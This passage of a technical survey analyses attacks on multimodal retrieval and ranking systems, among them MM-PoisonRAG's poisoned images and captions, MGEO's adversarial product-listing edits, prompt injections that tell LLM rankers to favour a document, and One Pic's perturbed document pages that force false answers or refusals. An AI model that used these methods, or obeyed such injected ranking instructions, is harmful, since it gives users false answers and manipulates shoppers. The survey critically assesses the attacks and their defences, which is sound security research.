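| Optimised against the retriever | 88.8 | 74.4 | 75.2 |

Reranking put the plausible poisoned entries first more often. Ha and colleagues used 125 MultimodalQA questions, so the first row corresponds to 45 questions with CLIP alone, 69 with LLaVA as the reranker and 86 with Qwen-VL-Chat. LLaVA therefore replaced CLIP's top-ranked image with the poisoned one for at least 24 questions, and Qwen-VL-Chat did so for at least 41.

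Both models chose the poisoned entry far more often than a reranker that picked one of the first five entries at random, which would choose it for at most 20% of the questions. The extra chances it gets from being allowed anywhere in the first five therefore can't explain the result alone. The models must have scored it as more relevant than its competitors, which normally included the right image. The likely reason is the caption, which the attacker writes to fit the question, whereas the genuine captions in this collection are mostly bare names. Captions, which RagVL's reranker needed to do better than CLIP on WebQA, help the attacker here.

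Reranking has the opposite effect on the optimised images. CLIP ranked the poisoned image first for 111 questions, and after reranking it was still first for 93 (LLaVA) or 94 (Qwen-VL-Chat). The perturbation raises CLIP's similarity score, but the local objective does not include the VLM's score, so it is unsurprising that part of the advantage disappears at the second stage. Reranking still gave little protection, because the reranker chose the poisoned entry for about three questions in four.

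Reranking also reduced the value of white-box access. With the retriever alone, the attack succeeded on 66 more questions with an optimised image than with a plausible one. The difference fell to 24 with LLaVA as reranker and to 8 with Qwen-VL-Chat. An attacker with no access to any model therefore does nearly as well as one who can compute gradients through the retriever, at least when Qwen-VL-Chat does the reranking.

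The sample has only 125 questions, so each question is worth 0.8 points and each percentage in the table has a margin of error of around eight points either way. The difference of 8 questions could therefore be chance, and so could some of the difference between LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat. The changes from the first column to the other two are more reliable because they compare the same questions with and without a reranker. Even on the least favourable assumption about which questions changed, differences of this size would be unlikely to arise by chance.

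### Reaching the generator is not the same as being believed

The generator receives only one entry per MultimodalQA question, so a poisoned entry that gets through replaces the true one, and true recall can't exceed 100% minus poisoned recall. For the optimised images without a reranker, that limit is 11.2%. For the plausible images, reranking with Qwen-VL-Chat lowers the limit from 64.0% with the retriever alone to 31.2%.

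Yet the generator gave the attacker's answer less often than this would suggest. The highest success rate that Ha and colleagues report for the local attacks is 56%, compared with a poisoned recall of 88.8%. For about a third of the questions, then, the generator saw only a false entry and still did not give the false answer.

Some of these cases may be near misses, since exact matching counts "dark green" as a failure when the attacker wanted "green". In others, the generated picture may not have shown the false detail clearly, or the model may have guessed. These failures do little to help the user, because the model could not answer the question by itself and the right image was not retrieved. The attack success rate therefore understates how many people get no correct answer, and recall and accuracy are needed to count them.

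### Five entries for five places

The global attacks affect the shortlist in different ways, and the number of entries the attacker adds matters as much as the attacker's access. Suppose someone adds five images to the tourist office's collection, each with a similarity of 0.6 to any question a visitor might ask. If the system shortlists five candidates, the new images take all five places. Entry A, the red lighthouse, has a similarity of 0.29 and ranks no higher than seventh, so it never reaches the reranker, which would have scored it 0.93.

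True recall is then zero, no matter how well the reranker was trained. The attacker doesn't need to mislead the reranker, because all five entries it can choose from are poisoned. A threshold might discard them all, but the generator would then have no retrieved evidence, which for these questions is not much better.

One poisoned entry takes only one of the five places, so the genuine images that ranked in the first four remain and the reranker can still pick them. To do comparable damage, a single entry must be selected by the reranker and then influence the answer, which is why the full-access attack has additional terms.

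The five-entry result depends on the length of the shortlist. With RagVL's 20 candidates, five poisoned entries would leave 15 places, and a reranker that scored the poisoned images as irrelevant could recover most of the evidence. The attacker could add 20 entries instead, which takes little extra effort if the system accepts near-copies, though a batch of similar images is easier for an operator to spot.

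### Lost evidence and a steered generator

A wrong answer can mean that the true evidence never reached the generator. It can also mean that the evidence was there and the poisoned entry overrode it. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two, but accuracy and true recall together do. These are the results on WebQA with Qwen-VL-Chat in both roles and captions available to the reranker:

| Global attack | Poisoned entries | True recall | Accuracy |
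|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever-only | 5 | 0% | 15.0% |
| Full-access | 1 | 52.9% | 0.0% |

The retriever-only attack removed all the evidence, but the model still answered 15.0% of the questions correctly. Ha and colleagues had dropped every question that either model could answer closed-book, so these correct answers may be guesses. Many WebQA questions offer a choice. One of Chen and colleagues' examples asks which of two named guitars looks more like a tool for cutting a tree. A model that guessed wrong in the closed-book test may guess right when the prompt changes, and a score based on key entities gives credit for naming the right guitar.

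The full-access attack left more than half of the relevant images in place, yet the model answered no questions correctly. The poisoned image must have steered the replies, as the third term of the objective is designed to make it do, because lost evidence alone would not push accuracy below the 15.0% that a generator scored with no evidence at all. The image must also have reached the generator for practically every question.

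A true recall of 52.9% is also better than it sounds, because the generator receives only two entries on WebQA, and if one is poisoned, there is room for only one correct image. Chen and colleagues state that 44% of the image questions need more than one source. If the filtered questions have the same mix, and each multi-source question needs two images, a hundred questions call for 56 + 88 = 144 images, of which at most 100 can reach the generator. The maximum recall would then be about 69%, or lower if CLIP failed to shortlist some of the images. So the reranker often filled the remaining place with a correct image, but the answers were still wrong.

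The two failures need different repairs. When evidence is missing, a longer shortlist or a limit on near-identical entries may bring it back. Neither would help much against a steered generator, which already had the right photograph in its prompt. An operator who monitored only recall would see very low recall in the first case and middling recall in the second, even though users of the second system get no correct answers.

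### Does minimal access do the most damage?

Ha and colleagues claim that the attacker with minimal access does the most damage. For true recall on WebQA this is correct, since the retriever-only attack reduced it to zero and the full-access attack did not. For accuracy, which is what a user notices, the order is the reverse: 15.0% against 0.0%. The total failure in the paper's summary, 0% accuracy after a single insertion, is likewise a result of the full-access attack. (The paper's text and its table differ slightly on the full-access figures.)

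The comparison is also uneven, because the retriever-only attack used five entries and the full-access attack used one. Five entries are enough to fill the shortlist, so the difference in recall may come from the number of entries and have little to do with access. Separating the two effects would require running the retriever-only attack with one entry and the full-access attack with five. With one entry, the retriever-only attack would leave the reranker four other candidates, and its effect on recall would probably be much smaller.

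"Minimal" also needs qualification. The retriever-only attacker has CLIP's weights, computes gradients through them and knows the questions. The black-box attacker has the least access in these experiments, and adds a plausible picture with a false caption but never causes a collapse. The results do support a weaker claim, that an attacker with access to only the retriever can deprive the whole system of its evidence by adding a handful of entries. This is worrying because many systems use a public version of CLIP.

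### Different models in the two roles

In the main experiments, one model both reranks and answers, which helps the full-access attacker. The reranker and generator terms pass through the same image encoder and language model, so a perturbation that changes the model's internal representation of the image can serve both. The effect was weaker when Ha and colleagues used different models for the two roles.

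This fits how the perturbation is computed. Its gradients describe how one particular set of weights responds to small changes in the pixels, and a model with a different encoder may hardly respond to the same changes. An image optimised for LLaVA may rank first when LLaVA reranks but have little effect on an answer that Qwen-VL-Chat writes. An attacker who knew both models could include both in the objective, but the same pixels would then have to meet an additional requirement.

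Chen and colleagues called using a single model for both tasks a promising research direction because theirs still performed competitively. The mixed-model result is a reason against doing so, but separate models are not safe either. Five poisoned entries that fill the shortlist corrupt the results before either VLM is involved, and both models can read a false caption.

### Other retrievers

An attacker may not know which retriever a system uses, but Ha and colleagues report that the local attacks disrupted answers with four different retrievers without any new optimisation. This is largely expected for the black-box version, because the entry was never fitted to any model, and a picture of a lighthouse is similar to a question about a lighthouse in any reasonable embedding space.

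The optimised version is best compared with the same entry before optimisation. Even if a new retriever did not respond to the perturbation, the image would still show what the question asks about and would still rank first for a fair share of questions, as the plausible images did for 36.0% of them with CLIP. Success with another retriever is therefore evidence that the attack carries over, but only the success beyond what the unoptimised entry achieves with that retriever can be attributed to the perturbation.

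The paper's summary makes this claim only for the local attacks. The image in a global attack has no plausible content, so its high score depends on where one encoder places it in the embedding space, and another encoder may place it elsewhere.

### Why the detection tests failed

Both kinds of attack got past the existing defences that Ha and colleagues tested. A common defence in text-only systems is to paraphrase the question before the search, in the hope that an entry fitted to the original wording will no longer match. CLIP's training works against this because sentences that describe the same picture should have similar vectors. A paraphrase therefore lands near the original question and near any image that an attacker has moved there. *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) presents a later attack that also survived paraphrasing.

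Attempts to detect the poisoned entries themselves did no better. The black-box local attack seems to leave little for a detector to use. The image contains no perturbation, the caption is ordinary prose without instructions, and the attacker made the two to match. Only the fact is wrong, and noticing that requires an independent source. A check for consistency between image and caption might even rate such an entry above a genuine photograph with a vague caption.

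The global images should be easier to detect. According to the argument about the mean direction *m*, they are close to questions on many subjects, while a genuine photograph is close to only a few. A detector can pick this up only by comparing each entry with many unrelated questions. If it compares an entry only with the current question, it finds a high similarity, as it would for a good match.

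### Known questions, old models and few entries

All four attacks assume that the attacker knows the questions in advance. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) criticises this assumption, which it describes as common to most attacks on multimodal systems. The assumption matters more for the local attacks, because an entry about the lighthouse doesn't help the attacker with a question about the harbour. The global attacks aim at the average of many questions, and a decent sample of similar questions has nearly the same average as the full set. In principle, then, a global attacker could attack at least the retriever without knowing the exact wording of the questions.

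LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat date from 2023, and neither was designed as a reranker. A model such as Qwen3-VL-Reranker, trained on many relevance judgements, would presumably be better at rejecting an image unrelated to the question. It would probably be no better at rejecting the green lighthouse, because that entry is relevant by every standard it learned. The gradient-based results are specific to particular model weights, so an attacker would have to recompute the perturbations for newer models.

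The generator's short input also helps the attacker. On MultimodalQA the generator receives one entry, so if that entry is false, nothing else in the prompt contradicts it. On WebQA it receives two, so at most one can contradict a false entry. Current models accept far more images, so a system could pass on ten or twenty entries and let the generator compare them. One false entry about a lighthouse could then be outnumbered by true ones, although an archive may well have only one photograph of the lighthouse. A longer input is less certain to help against the full-access attack, because on WebQA the steered generator failed even when the correct image was in its prompt.

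## Multimodal Generative Engine Optimization: pushing a product up a ranking

Generative engine optimization is the practice of editing a web page or product listing so that AI search and recommendation systems show it more often. *Multimodal Generative Engine Optimization* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an attack on a VLM that ranks products. Its method, MGEO, edits a listing's picture and text together. A seller in an online shop would use it to get a higher ranking, whereas in MM-PoisonRAG getting past the reranker was a step towards a false answer. All MGEO figures in this section are from the paper's January 2026 version.

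### Ten products in one prompt

Du and colleagues collected Amazon product pages in ten categories, such as baby strollers, lipstick and mops. The ranker is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose VLM with about 7 billion parameters. Its prompt contains the pictures of ten products, then their names and descriptions, then a request to rank them from most to least recommended. The model replies with a numbered list and a sentence or so about each product.

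This is listwise reranking, but the model computes no score for each product. A product's rank is simply its place in the written list. The attacker therefore tries to raise the probability of a piece of text, a list with the target product first:

maximise *P*(*R*\* | *q*, the nine other products, the edited target),

where *q* is the shopper's request and *R*\* the desired list. Every product takes a turn as the target while the other nine stay as they are.

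### What the seller may change

The attacker controls one listing and can alter the pixels of its picture and add text to its description. Du and colleagues also give the attacker white-box access to the ranker. They acknowledge that a real seller would not have the shop's model and would have to use a public one as a surrogate. However, they optimise and test the edits on the same model, so their experiments don't show how well the edits would work on another.

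Three quantities determine the changes to the picture:

*L*(image) = *L*(target) + λ₁ *L*(smoothness) + λ₂ *L*(magnitude).

The first term falls as the desired list becomes more probable. The second penalises abrupt differences between the changes to neighbouring pixels, and the third penalises the total change, with more weight on the product than on the background. Many attacks set a fixed cap ε on the change to any pixel value, but these penalties let the optimiser make a visible change if it improves the rank enough. One product rose from tenth to first place this way, but Du and colleagues count it as a failure because a moderator would notice the obvious flaws in its picture. Other products needed only slight changes. The paper supports its claim that the changes are invisible with example pictures, but reports no test with viewers.

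The text has similar constraints. One term rewards fluency and fit with the original description, and another penalises open requests for a high rank. The published example, for a children's basketball, still has words missing and ends in a fragment, though shoppers might take it for careless copywriting.

### Why the picture and the text take turns

MGEO optimises the pixels directly, but it has to optimise a continuous stand-in for the text and then convert that to real tokens, which can lose some of the gain.

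The effect of each edit also depends on the other. The pictures come first in the prompt, so by the time the model processes a description, attention has already mixed in information from the picture. If *s* measures how strongly the model favours the target, a picture change δ and a text change τ have a combined effect of

*s*(δ, τ) = *s*(0, 0) + *a*(δ) + *b*(τ) + *c*(δ, τ),

where *a* and *b* are the separate effects and *c* is the interaction between them. An attacker who optimises the picture beside the original text, and the text beside the original picture, ignores *c*. MGEO holds the picture fixed while it improves the text, then holds the new text fixed while it improves the picture, and repeats this over several rounds. Each step can then exploit the interaction.

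Du and colleagues do not report a test that puts a separately optimised picture and a separately optimised text into one listing. Their results therefore show the effect of editing both parts, but not what alternating between them adds.

### How far the products rose

| Edit to the listing | Average change in rank | Share of the largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|
| Picture and text together (MGEO) | −2.25 | 50% |
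| Picture only | −1.30 | 29% |
| Text only | −0.73 | 16% |
| Rewritten by commercial AI models | −0.30 | 7% |

A negative number means a rise towards first place. Ten products have an average rank of 5.5, so moving every target to first place would give an average change of −4.5. This is the largest possible average rise, although Du and colleagues describe it as the expected result of random promotion. Shuffling the list at random would give an average change of zero.

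For the last row, one OpenAI model added to the description and another edited the picture, and neither had any information about the ranker. Frying pans edited this way fell by half a place on average. Making a listing more attractive to people evidently does little to raise its rank. The comparison is weak, though, because a seller could also try several versions and keep the one that ranked best.

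Stricter penalties on the picture reduced MGEO's average rise to 1.53 places. Removing the magnitude penalty increased the rise to 2.72 places but visibly distorted the picture. Removing both penalties gave a rise of only 2.29 places, which surprised Du and colleagues. They suspect that the optimisation overfitted the picture to a reply that begins with the target's name, whereas the model often writes an introduction first.

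In one example, an attack raised a set of mop pads from ninth place to fourth. A rival flat mop, whose listing was unchanged, rose from sixth to first. Both listings advertise a design that separates clean from dirty water, and the model's comments on both products included this feature. The edited listing may have changed how the model weighted product features across all ten products, which could not happen if it scored each one separately. This is only one example, though, and the order might also vary from run to run.

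### Is the joint gain more than the sum?

Du and colleagues state that the joint effect exceeds the two separate effects combined. On average it does, by 2.25 places to 2.03. The categories look less consistent:

| Category | Text only | Picture only | Sum | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby stroller | −0.4 | −1.3 | −1.7 | −3.9 |
| Basketball | −1.7 | −0.4 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| Chips | −0.9 | −1.4 | −2.3 | −1.9 |
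| Desk lamp | −2.2 | −1.3 | −3.5 | −1.4 |
| Juice | −0.4 | −2.1 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Keyboard | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −1.7 |
| Lipstick | −0.4 | −2.1 | −2.5 | −2.2 |
| Mop | −0.7 | −1.2 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Non-stick pan | −0.6 | −1.2 | −1.8 | −2.6 |
| Yoga mat | −0.4 | −1.4 | −1.8 | −1.8 |

The joint gain is larger than the sum of the picture-only and text-only gains in four categories, equal in two and smaller in four. The average excess is 0.22 places, all of it from baby strollers; the other nine categories average zero. The standard error across the ten categories is about 0.4, so these figures are not evidence of synergy. They do support the simpler claim that editing both the picture and the text works better than editing one. The joint attack beat the picture-only attack in every category, and beat the text-only attack in every category except desk lamps, where it did worse.

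Ranks are also a poor measure of interaction between edits. Suppose a rival leads the target by 1.0 in score and each edit adds 0.6. Neither edit alone changes the order, but together they add 1.2 and move the target up one place. The edits appear to reinforce each other in the ranks, even though their effects on the score are additive. The opposite happens to a product in second place when either edit alone would move it to first, because applying both still gains only one place. Measuring the interaction properly would require the probabilities that the attack already computes.

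### Text attacks without pictures

The small effect of text in MGEO may be partly due to its text method, which is adapted from StealthRank, an earlier attack on text-only rankers. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) compared StealthRank with their own gradient-based method, RAF, on four text-only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They shuffled the products because previous tests had always put the target last in the prompt. Across three product categories and the four models, the target's average rank was 3.65 with RAF and 5.66 with StealthRank. Without any attack it should be about 5.5, though they assumed this figure and did not measure it. StealthRank therefore seems to have had no benefit in this test, and a better text method might have narrowed the gap between text and pictures in MGEO.

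Rankers can also be attacked without gradient methods. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested fixed instructions placed inside a document. One kind tells the model to name that document as the best, and another redefines what counts as relevant. The attack success rate is the share of valid replies in which the injection switches the model's choice from another document to the injected one.

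When a model had to pick the best of four documents, instructions of the second kind succeeded 84% of the time with Qwen3-8B and nearly 100% of the time with Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini. Larger models were generally more vulnerable, although the smallest Qwen3 model was an exception in some tests. The Flan-T5 models, which have a separate encoder that reads the whole input in both directions before a decoder writes the reply, were highly resistant, with average success rates of about 3%. VLM rerankers do not normally use this design, and LLaVA and the Qwen models read text in one direction only.

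Yin and colleagues measured the damage to search quality by putting instructions into every irrelevant document among 100 candidates. In the worst case, Llama-3.3-70B's nDCG fell from 72.9 to 7.4, below the 50.6 of plain keyword search. Flan-T5-XL stayed at about 69. This attack is much larger than one seller editing one listing, so the drop indicates how far search quality can fall when manipulation is widespread. The study leaves out pointwise scoring because the instructions target comparisons between documents, so it provides no direct evidence about the yes-or-no scores that RagVL and Qwen3-VL-Reranker use.

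### Which attacks survive a full pipeline

In all these ranking experiments, the manipulated item is already on the shortlist. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the item must first be retrieved. Its text-only system searches Amazon products by keyword or by vector and gives the top ten to a listwise reranker. The reranker's top five go to a generator, which recommends three. Qwen3-8B is both the reranker and the generator.

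The experiments tested seven attacks by editing products that the reranker would normally put in tenth place, with 200 queries for each type of search. One attack is a fixed instruction. Three others, TAP and two versions of CORE, use a language model to write and refine the text. One version of CORE adds reviews and the other adds reasoning. According to the University of Illinois, CORE changes only the retrieved content and needs no access to the model. The last three attacks, RAF, StealthRank and the older STS, are gradient-based.

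The table gives percentages of queries, averaged over the two types of search. "Fixed shortlist" means that the edited product stays among the ten candidates regardless of how the edit affects retrieval. In the other three columns, the system searches again after the edit.

| Attack | Recommended, fixed shortlist | Still retrieved | Reaches generator | Recommended, full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
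| Fixed instruction | 44 | 59 | 21 | 15 |
| CORE (reviews) | 55 | 92 | 61 | 47 |
| CORE (reasoning) | 50 | 95 | 68 | 54 |
| TAP | 57 | 88 | 43 | 40 |
| Gradient-based (three attacks) | 1–2 | 71–77 | 2–5 | 1–2 |

Retrieval weakens the fixed instruction most, because adding the instruction makes the listing less similar to the query. About 40% of the edited products drop out before they reach the reranker. CORE with reasoning does slightly better in the full pipeline because its text tends to repeat the query, which raises the listing's retrieval score.

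Yin and colleagues conclude that gradient-based attacks lose their effect in the stages before the generator. Their figures suggest, however, that these attacks had little effect to begin with. When the generator directly received a fixed shortlist of ten products, with the edited one in tenth place, it recommended that product in only 1% to 2% of cases. Xing and colleagues got much better results with RAF, so the outcome may depend on the model and the product data.

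The conclusion that earlier studies overstated the threat also depends on where a product starts. For products normally in tenth place, the full pipeline reduced average success from 28.5% to 21.4% with keyword search and from 31.5% to 24.0% with vector search. For those in sixth place, just below the cut, average success fell from 34.3% to 32.0% with keyword search and rose from 31.4% to 34.1% with vector search.

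A small text classifier that Yin and colleagues trained to detect these attacks caught most of them, but when one in ten documents was an attack, about 29% of the documents it flagged were not attacks. Such a classifier could detect MGEO's text but not its changes to the image.

### Reranking helps the attacker, truncation takes some back

Yin and colleagues also measured the reranker's effect separately. They fixed the ten retrieved products, edited the one in tenth place, and measured how often the generator included it in its three recommendations. Adding a reranker that reordered the ten without removing any raised this rate by 16.5 percentage points, averaged over the seven attacks. The average gain was 25.5 points for the fixed instruction and the three attacks written by a language model, and 4.5 points for the gradient-based attacks. Passing only the top five to the generator then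 lowered the average rate by 4.6 points, for a net gain of 11.9.

The paper writes these changes with a percent sign, but they are differences in percentage points. Elsewhere it describes CORE's rise from 49.5% to 53.5% as a gain of about 4%, which is correct only in percentage points.

Since the reordering removed nothing, the first effect must come from the order in which the generator reads the products. Yin and colleagues swapped edited products between sixth and tenth place. Under every attack, the generator recommended them more often from sixth place, whereas the reranker tended to favour them in tenth. A manipulated product near the bottom of the shortlist therefore benefits twice, because the reranker tends to move late entries up and the generator then recommends early entries more often. In MM-PoisonRAG, reranking likewise helped plausible false entries but pushed back some of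 the images optimised for the retriever.

Truncating the list to the top five lowered the fixed instruction's success rate by only 0.5 points, because that attack usually put its product well inside the top five. It lowered TAP's by 17.0 points, because TAP often raised a product only to between sixth and tenth. TAP then succeeded 5.8 points less often than it did without a reranker, so the reranker and the cut together worked as a defence against it. RagVL's stricter cut, to one or two entries, would presumably stop more attacks of this kind, but it also leaves the generator little to check a false entry against.

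The cut also makes it hard to apply MGEO's results to a system that writes answers. A three-place rise from tenth to seventh leaves a product outside the top five, while a one-place rise from sixth to fifth gets it in. Du and colleagues do not report how many targets made such a cut. The mop pads that rose from ninth to fourth would have made it. Another product, which they used to illustrate different penalties, rose from eighth to sixth under most settings and would have missed it.

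### What the two kinds of reranker have in common

StealthRank's text method is the only attack tested both in MGEO and on the text-only Qwen3-8B reranker. It raised products by an average of 0.73 places in MGEO and by about the same on Qwen3-8B with a fixed shortlist. The close match is partly luck, because the MGEO figure averages over products from every starting rank, while the Qwen3-8B figure covers products in last place, which had more room to rise and could not fall. Still, the method looks weak in both tests.

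Little else about the experiments is comparable. MGEO has white-box access, edits pixels and reports an average change in rank. The most successful text attacks work without gradients, and the pipeline study counts recommendations. We therefore cannot tell from these experiments whether a VLM reranker is easier to manipulate than a text-only one. A fair comparison would give a VLM and a text-only model the same products with the same edited descriptions, then add the pictures for the VLM.

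One criticism from the pipeline study does apply to MGEO, which also assumes that the edited product is on the shortlist. Its added text might make the product harder to retrieve, as the gradient-based texts did for about a quarter of queries. The edited picture would probably harm retrieval less if the retriever used a different image encoder.

The text studies also suggest that a seller may not need MGEO. CORE and TAP rely on repeated attempts and feedback, and a VLM reads the product description as well as the picture. *Led to Mislead* (2026) describes a language model trained on a ranker's feedback to write sentences that raise a document's rank. Du and colleagues did not try this type of attack on their VLM. It is uncertain how much any of these methods would achieve in a real shop. According to PPC Land, a July 2026 survey by Olivier Martinez of 45 studies of generative engine optimization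 found no technique with a stable effect on visibility or traffic across platforms.

None of these studies tests a dedicated multimodal reranker such as Qwen3-VL-Reranker. Du and colleagues used general VLMs, as Ha and colleagues had before them. *VENOMREC* (2026) also combines changes to pictures and text, but to promote items in a recommender system. Qwen3-VL-Reranker's two-logit score might be easier to attack with gradients than a written list, but its training on relevance might make that score harder to change. Running MGEO's picture attack on this reranker with the same ten categories could show which matters more.

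## One Pic Is All It Takes: a single poisoned page among document scans

In the attacks of Ha and colleagues, a poisoned entry could include a false claim in its caption. A scanned page has no caption, so the attacker has to use the page's pixels to influence both the retriever and the generator. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker can achieve by adding one such page to a collection. The attacker tried either to make the system give a chosen false answer to particular questions or to make it refuse every question. With access to the models' weights, the attacker often achieved the first goal, but achieved the second only against systems that search with CLIP. Without the weights, attempts to block every question failed.

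### Searching pages as pictures

Most systems that answer questions from PDF files extract the main text and either ignore charts and tables or run character recognition on them. A system that searches screenshots of whole pages does neither. *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues, 2025) reports that screenshot retrievers do about as well as strong text retrievers on pages full of prose, and better on slides.

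Some page retrievers compute one vector per page, as CLIP does for a photograph. GME, which its developers built from Qwen2-VL, is one of them. ColPali instead keeps 1,024 vectors per page, one for each patch in a grid of 32 by 32, as *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes. It also computes a vector for each token of the question. The score, called MaxSim, is

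*S*(*q*, *x*) = Σ*ᵢ* max*ⱼ* (*qᵢ* · *dⱼ*),

where *qᵢ* is the vector of the *i*-th question token and *dⱼ* the vector of the *j*-th patch of page *x*. For each token, the retriever takes the patch that matches best, and it adds up these best matches.

Suppose a visitor asks the tourist office about the Sunday ferry, and the office has a scanned timetable with three patches. In this made-up example, "Sunday" has inner products of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 with the patches, and "ferry" has 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3. MaxSim adds the highest value for each word, so the page scores 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. Patches that match neither word do not lower the score, so one relevant line is enough to retrieve a crowded page.

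### One page, two objectives

The poisoned page has to rank high and then determine the answer. Shereen and colleagues combine the two requirements in one quantity. With the signs reversed, so that the attacker increases it, this is

*J*(*x*) = λ₁ [Σ*ₜ* *S*(*q*, *x*) − Σ*ₒ* *S*(*q*, *x*)] + λ₂ [Σ*ₜ* log *P*(*a*\* | *q*, *X*) + Σ*ₒ* log *P*(*a* | *q*, *X*)].

The sums marked *t* run over the targeted questions and those marked *o* over all others. *X* is the set of pages the generator receives, including *x*, while *a*\* is the attacker's answer and *a* the correct one. The sums over other questions make a targeted attack hard to notice by keeping the poisoned page out of unrelated searches and leaving unrelated answers correct. In the universal attack, every question is a target, so these sums disappear.

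The attack can change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the altered page looks almost the same as the original, an ordinary page that is irrelevant to every question. A user who opened the cited source would find a page on some other subject, and would be more likely to notice the attack than if the source were a plausible false photograph.

The two objectives can conflict, as in MM-PoisonRAG's full-access attack. Shereen and colleagues say the optimisation could not balance them for ColPali and GME, but their main results show this only for ColPali. When they gave the poisoned page directly to the generator, its answers were much closer to the attacker's when the page had also been optimised for CLIP or GME rather than ColPali. ColPali's score depends on many separate patches, so raising it may use up more of the small change allowed to each pixel, but the experiments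 do not test this.

### False answers to chosen questions

The main dataset has 100 questions about artificial intelligence and 1,000 pages, with one relevant page per question. A second dataset has 52 questions and 1,538 pages from restaurant companies' environmental and social reports. CLIP, ColPali or GME retrieves a page, and one of three small VLMs (SmolVLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B or InternVL3-2B) writes the answer. The system has no reranker, and the generator normally receives only the top page.

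Shereen and colleagues use a separate text embedding model to measure how similar the generator's answer is to the one the attacker wanted, rather than counting false answers. A score of 1 means a verbatim match. A failed targeted attack can still score well above 0, because two different answers to the same question share much of their wording. Pages optimised for entirely different models had no visible effect but scored 0.46. For the similarity figures below, the generator received only the poisoned page, whether or not the retriever had found it.

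| Attack on one question | Ranked first | In the top five | Similarity to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, CLIP | 100% | 100% | 0.89–1.00 |
| White-box, ColPali | 40–60% | 80–100% | 0.55–0.80 |
| White-box, GME | 60–80% | 100% | 0.97–1.00 |
| Page made by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60–100% | 100% | 0.40–0.55 |
| Page made by GPT-5 | 20–40% | 40% | about 0.6–0.9 |
| Optimised for other models | 0% | 0% | 0.46 |

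The ranges cover the different generators and, in the rows for generated pages, the different retrievers. Each combination uses five starting pages and one question, so 60% means three successes out of five, and the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. On the restaurant reports, the white-box page ranked first in every run with all three retrievers, but with ColPali the similarity was only 0.40 to 0.46.

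The similarity of 0.55 against ColPali and InternVL3 is barely higher than that of a failed attack. The white-box results are therefore strong for CLIP and GME but mixed for ColPali. In the targeted tests, no retriever returned the poisoned page for an unrelated question.

Shereen and colleagues also made one page target a question and its four nearest neighbours, with the same refusal as the reply to all five. The page ranked first for 80% to 88% of these questions with CLIP but for only 12% to 24% with ColPali and GME. This test is more realistic because an attacker seldom knows a user's exact words and would want to cover a topic. In another test, one page had to produce different false answers to two unrelated questions. It ranked first for both questions with CLIP and in 40% to 60% of cases with ColPali and GME.

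### A refusal to every question

For the universal attack, Shereen and colleagues optimised the page on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The attacker wants the model to reply with a refusal, which has little in common with a normal answer, so a failed attack scores close to zero on the similarity measure in this test.

| Universal attack | Ranked first | In the top five | Similarity to the refusal |
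|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, CLIP | 90–98% | 99–100% | 0.96–1.00 |
| White-box, ColPali | 0% | 5–6% | 0.44–0.97 |
| White-box, GME | 0% | 13–19% | 0.99–1.00 |
| Optimised for several models, including the target's | 0–7% | 1–33% | 0.07–0.90 |
| Optimised only for other models | 0% | 0% | about 0 |
| Page made by GPT-5 or Gemini | 0% | 0% | about 0 |

Even with full access to the weights, the attack never put its page first with GME, and with ColPali it did so only on the restaurant reports, for at most 5% of questions. The generators were much more vulnerable. Given the page, most combinations produced the refusal almost word for word, so the systems that withstood the attack did so because the page did not reach the generator.

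CLIP is also a poor retriever for documents. Before any attack, it put the right page first for 21% of the questions, compared with 67% for ColPali and 58% for GME. The successful universal attack on CLIP therefore matters for collections of photographs, where CLIP works well, but less for the document systems that the study set out to examine.

Part of the explanation is that questions form a separate cluster in CLIP's space, which the global attacks on captioned images also exploited. The study's plots show no such separation for ColPali or GME. A universal page must score well on average over questions that point in different directions, while a genuine page only has to match its own. In the invented example for the global attacks, the ideal image scored 0.71 on average, which beats a genuine match that scores 0.3 but loses to one that scores 0.8.

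MaxSim also seems to help. A page whose three patches all have an inner product of 0.5 with both words of the ferry question would score 1.0 under MaxSim, well below the timetable's 1.5. If the retriever averaged over patches instead of taking the best one, this page would still score 1.0, but the timetable would drop to 0.73. When Shereen and colleagues replaced the maximum in ColPali's score with an average, the universal page came first for 25% of questions instead of none. But GME resisted with a single vector per page, so MaxSim can't be the whole explanation.

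Zhuang and colleagues had earlier obtained a less reassuring result. They also had the retriever's weights and altered one page, chosen from among the least relevant of about 1.2 million. The altered page reached the top ten for 26.4% of queries the attacker had not seen with ColPali, and for 41.9% with DSE, which uses one vector per page. But reaching the top ten is easier than ranking first, and their attack had no generator to influence. Their methods also limit how many pixels change but not how much each one changes, and the stronger methods leave noticeable marks. ColPali's resistance may therefore depend on the strict limit on pixel changes in the later study, and an attacker willing to leave visible marks could do better.

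### Attacks without the weights

Perturbations optimised on surrogate models did not transfer in these tests. Pages optimised for a different retriever and a different generator never entered the top five, for either goal. Optimising for several models at once made no difference when the target's models were not among them.

Transfer can fail at either retrieval or generation. When the target system shared only its generator with the models used to build the attack, the page steered the answer if the generator received it, but no retriever returned it. When the system shared only the retriever, the targeted page ranked first in 76% of runs, but the generated answer's similarity to the false answer was 0.45, the level of a failed attack. That page could still do harm by displacing the genuine one.

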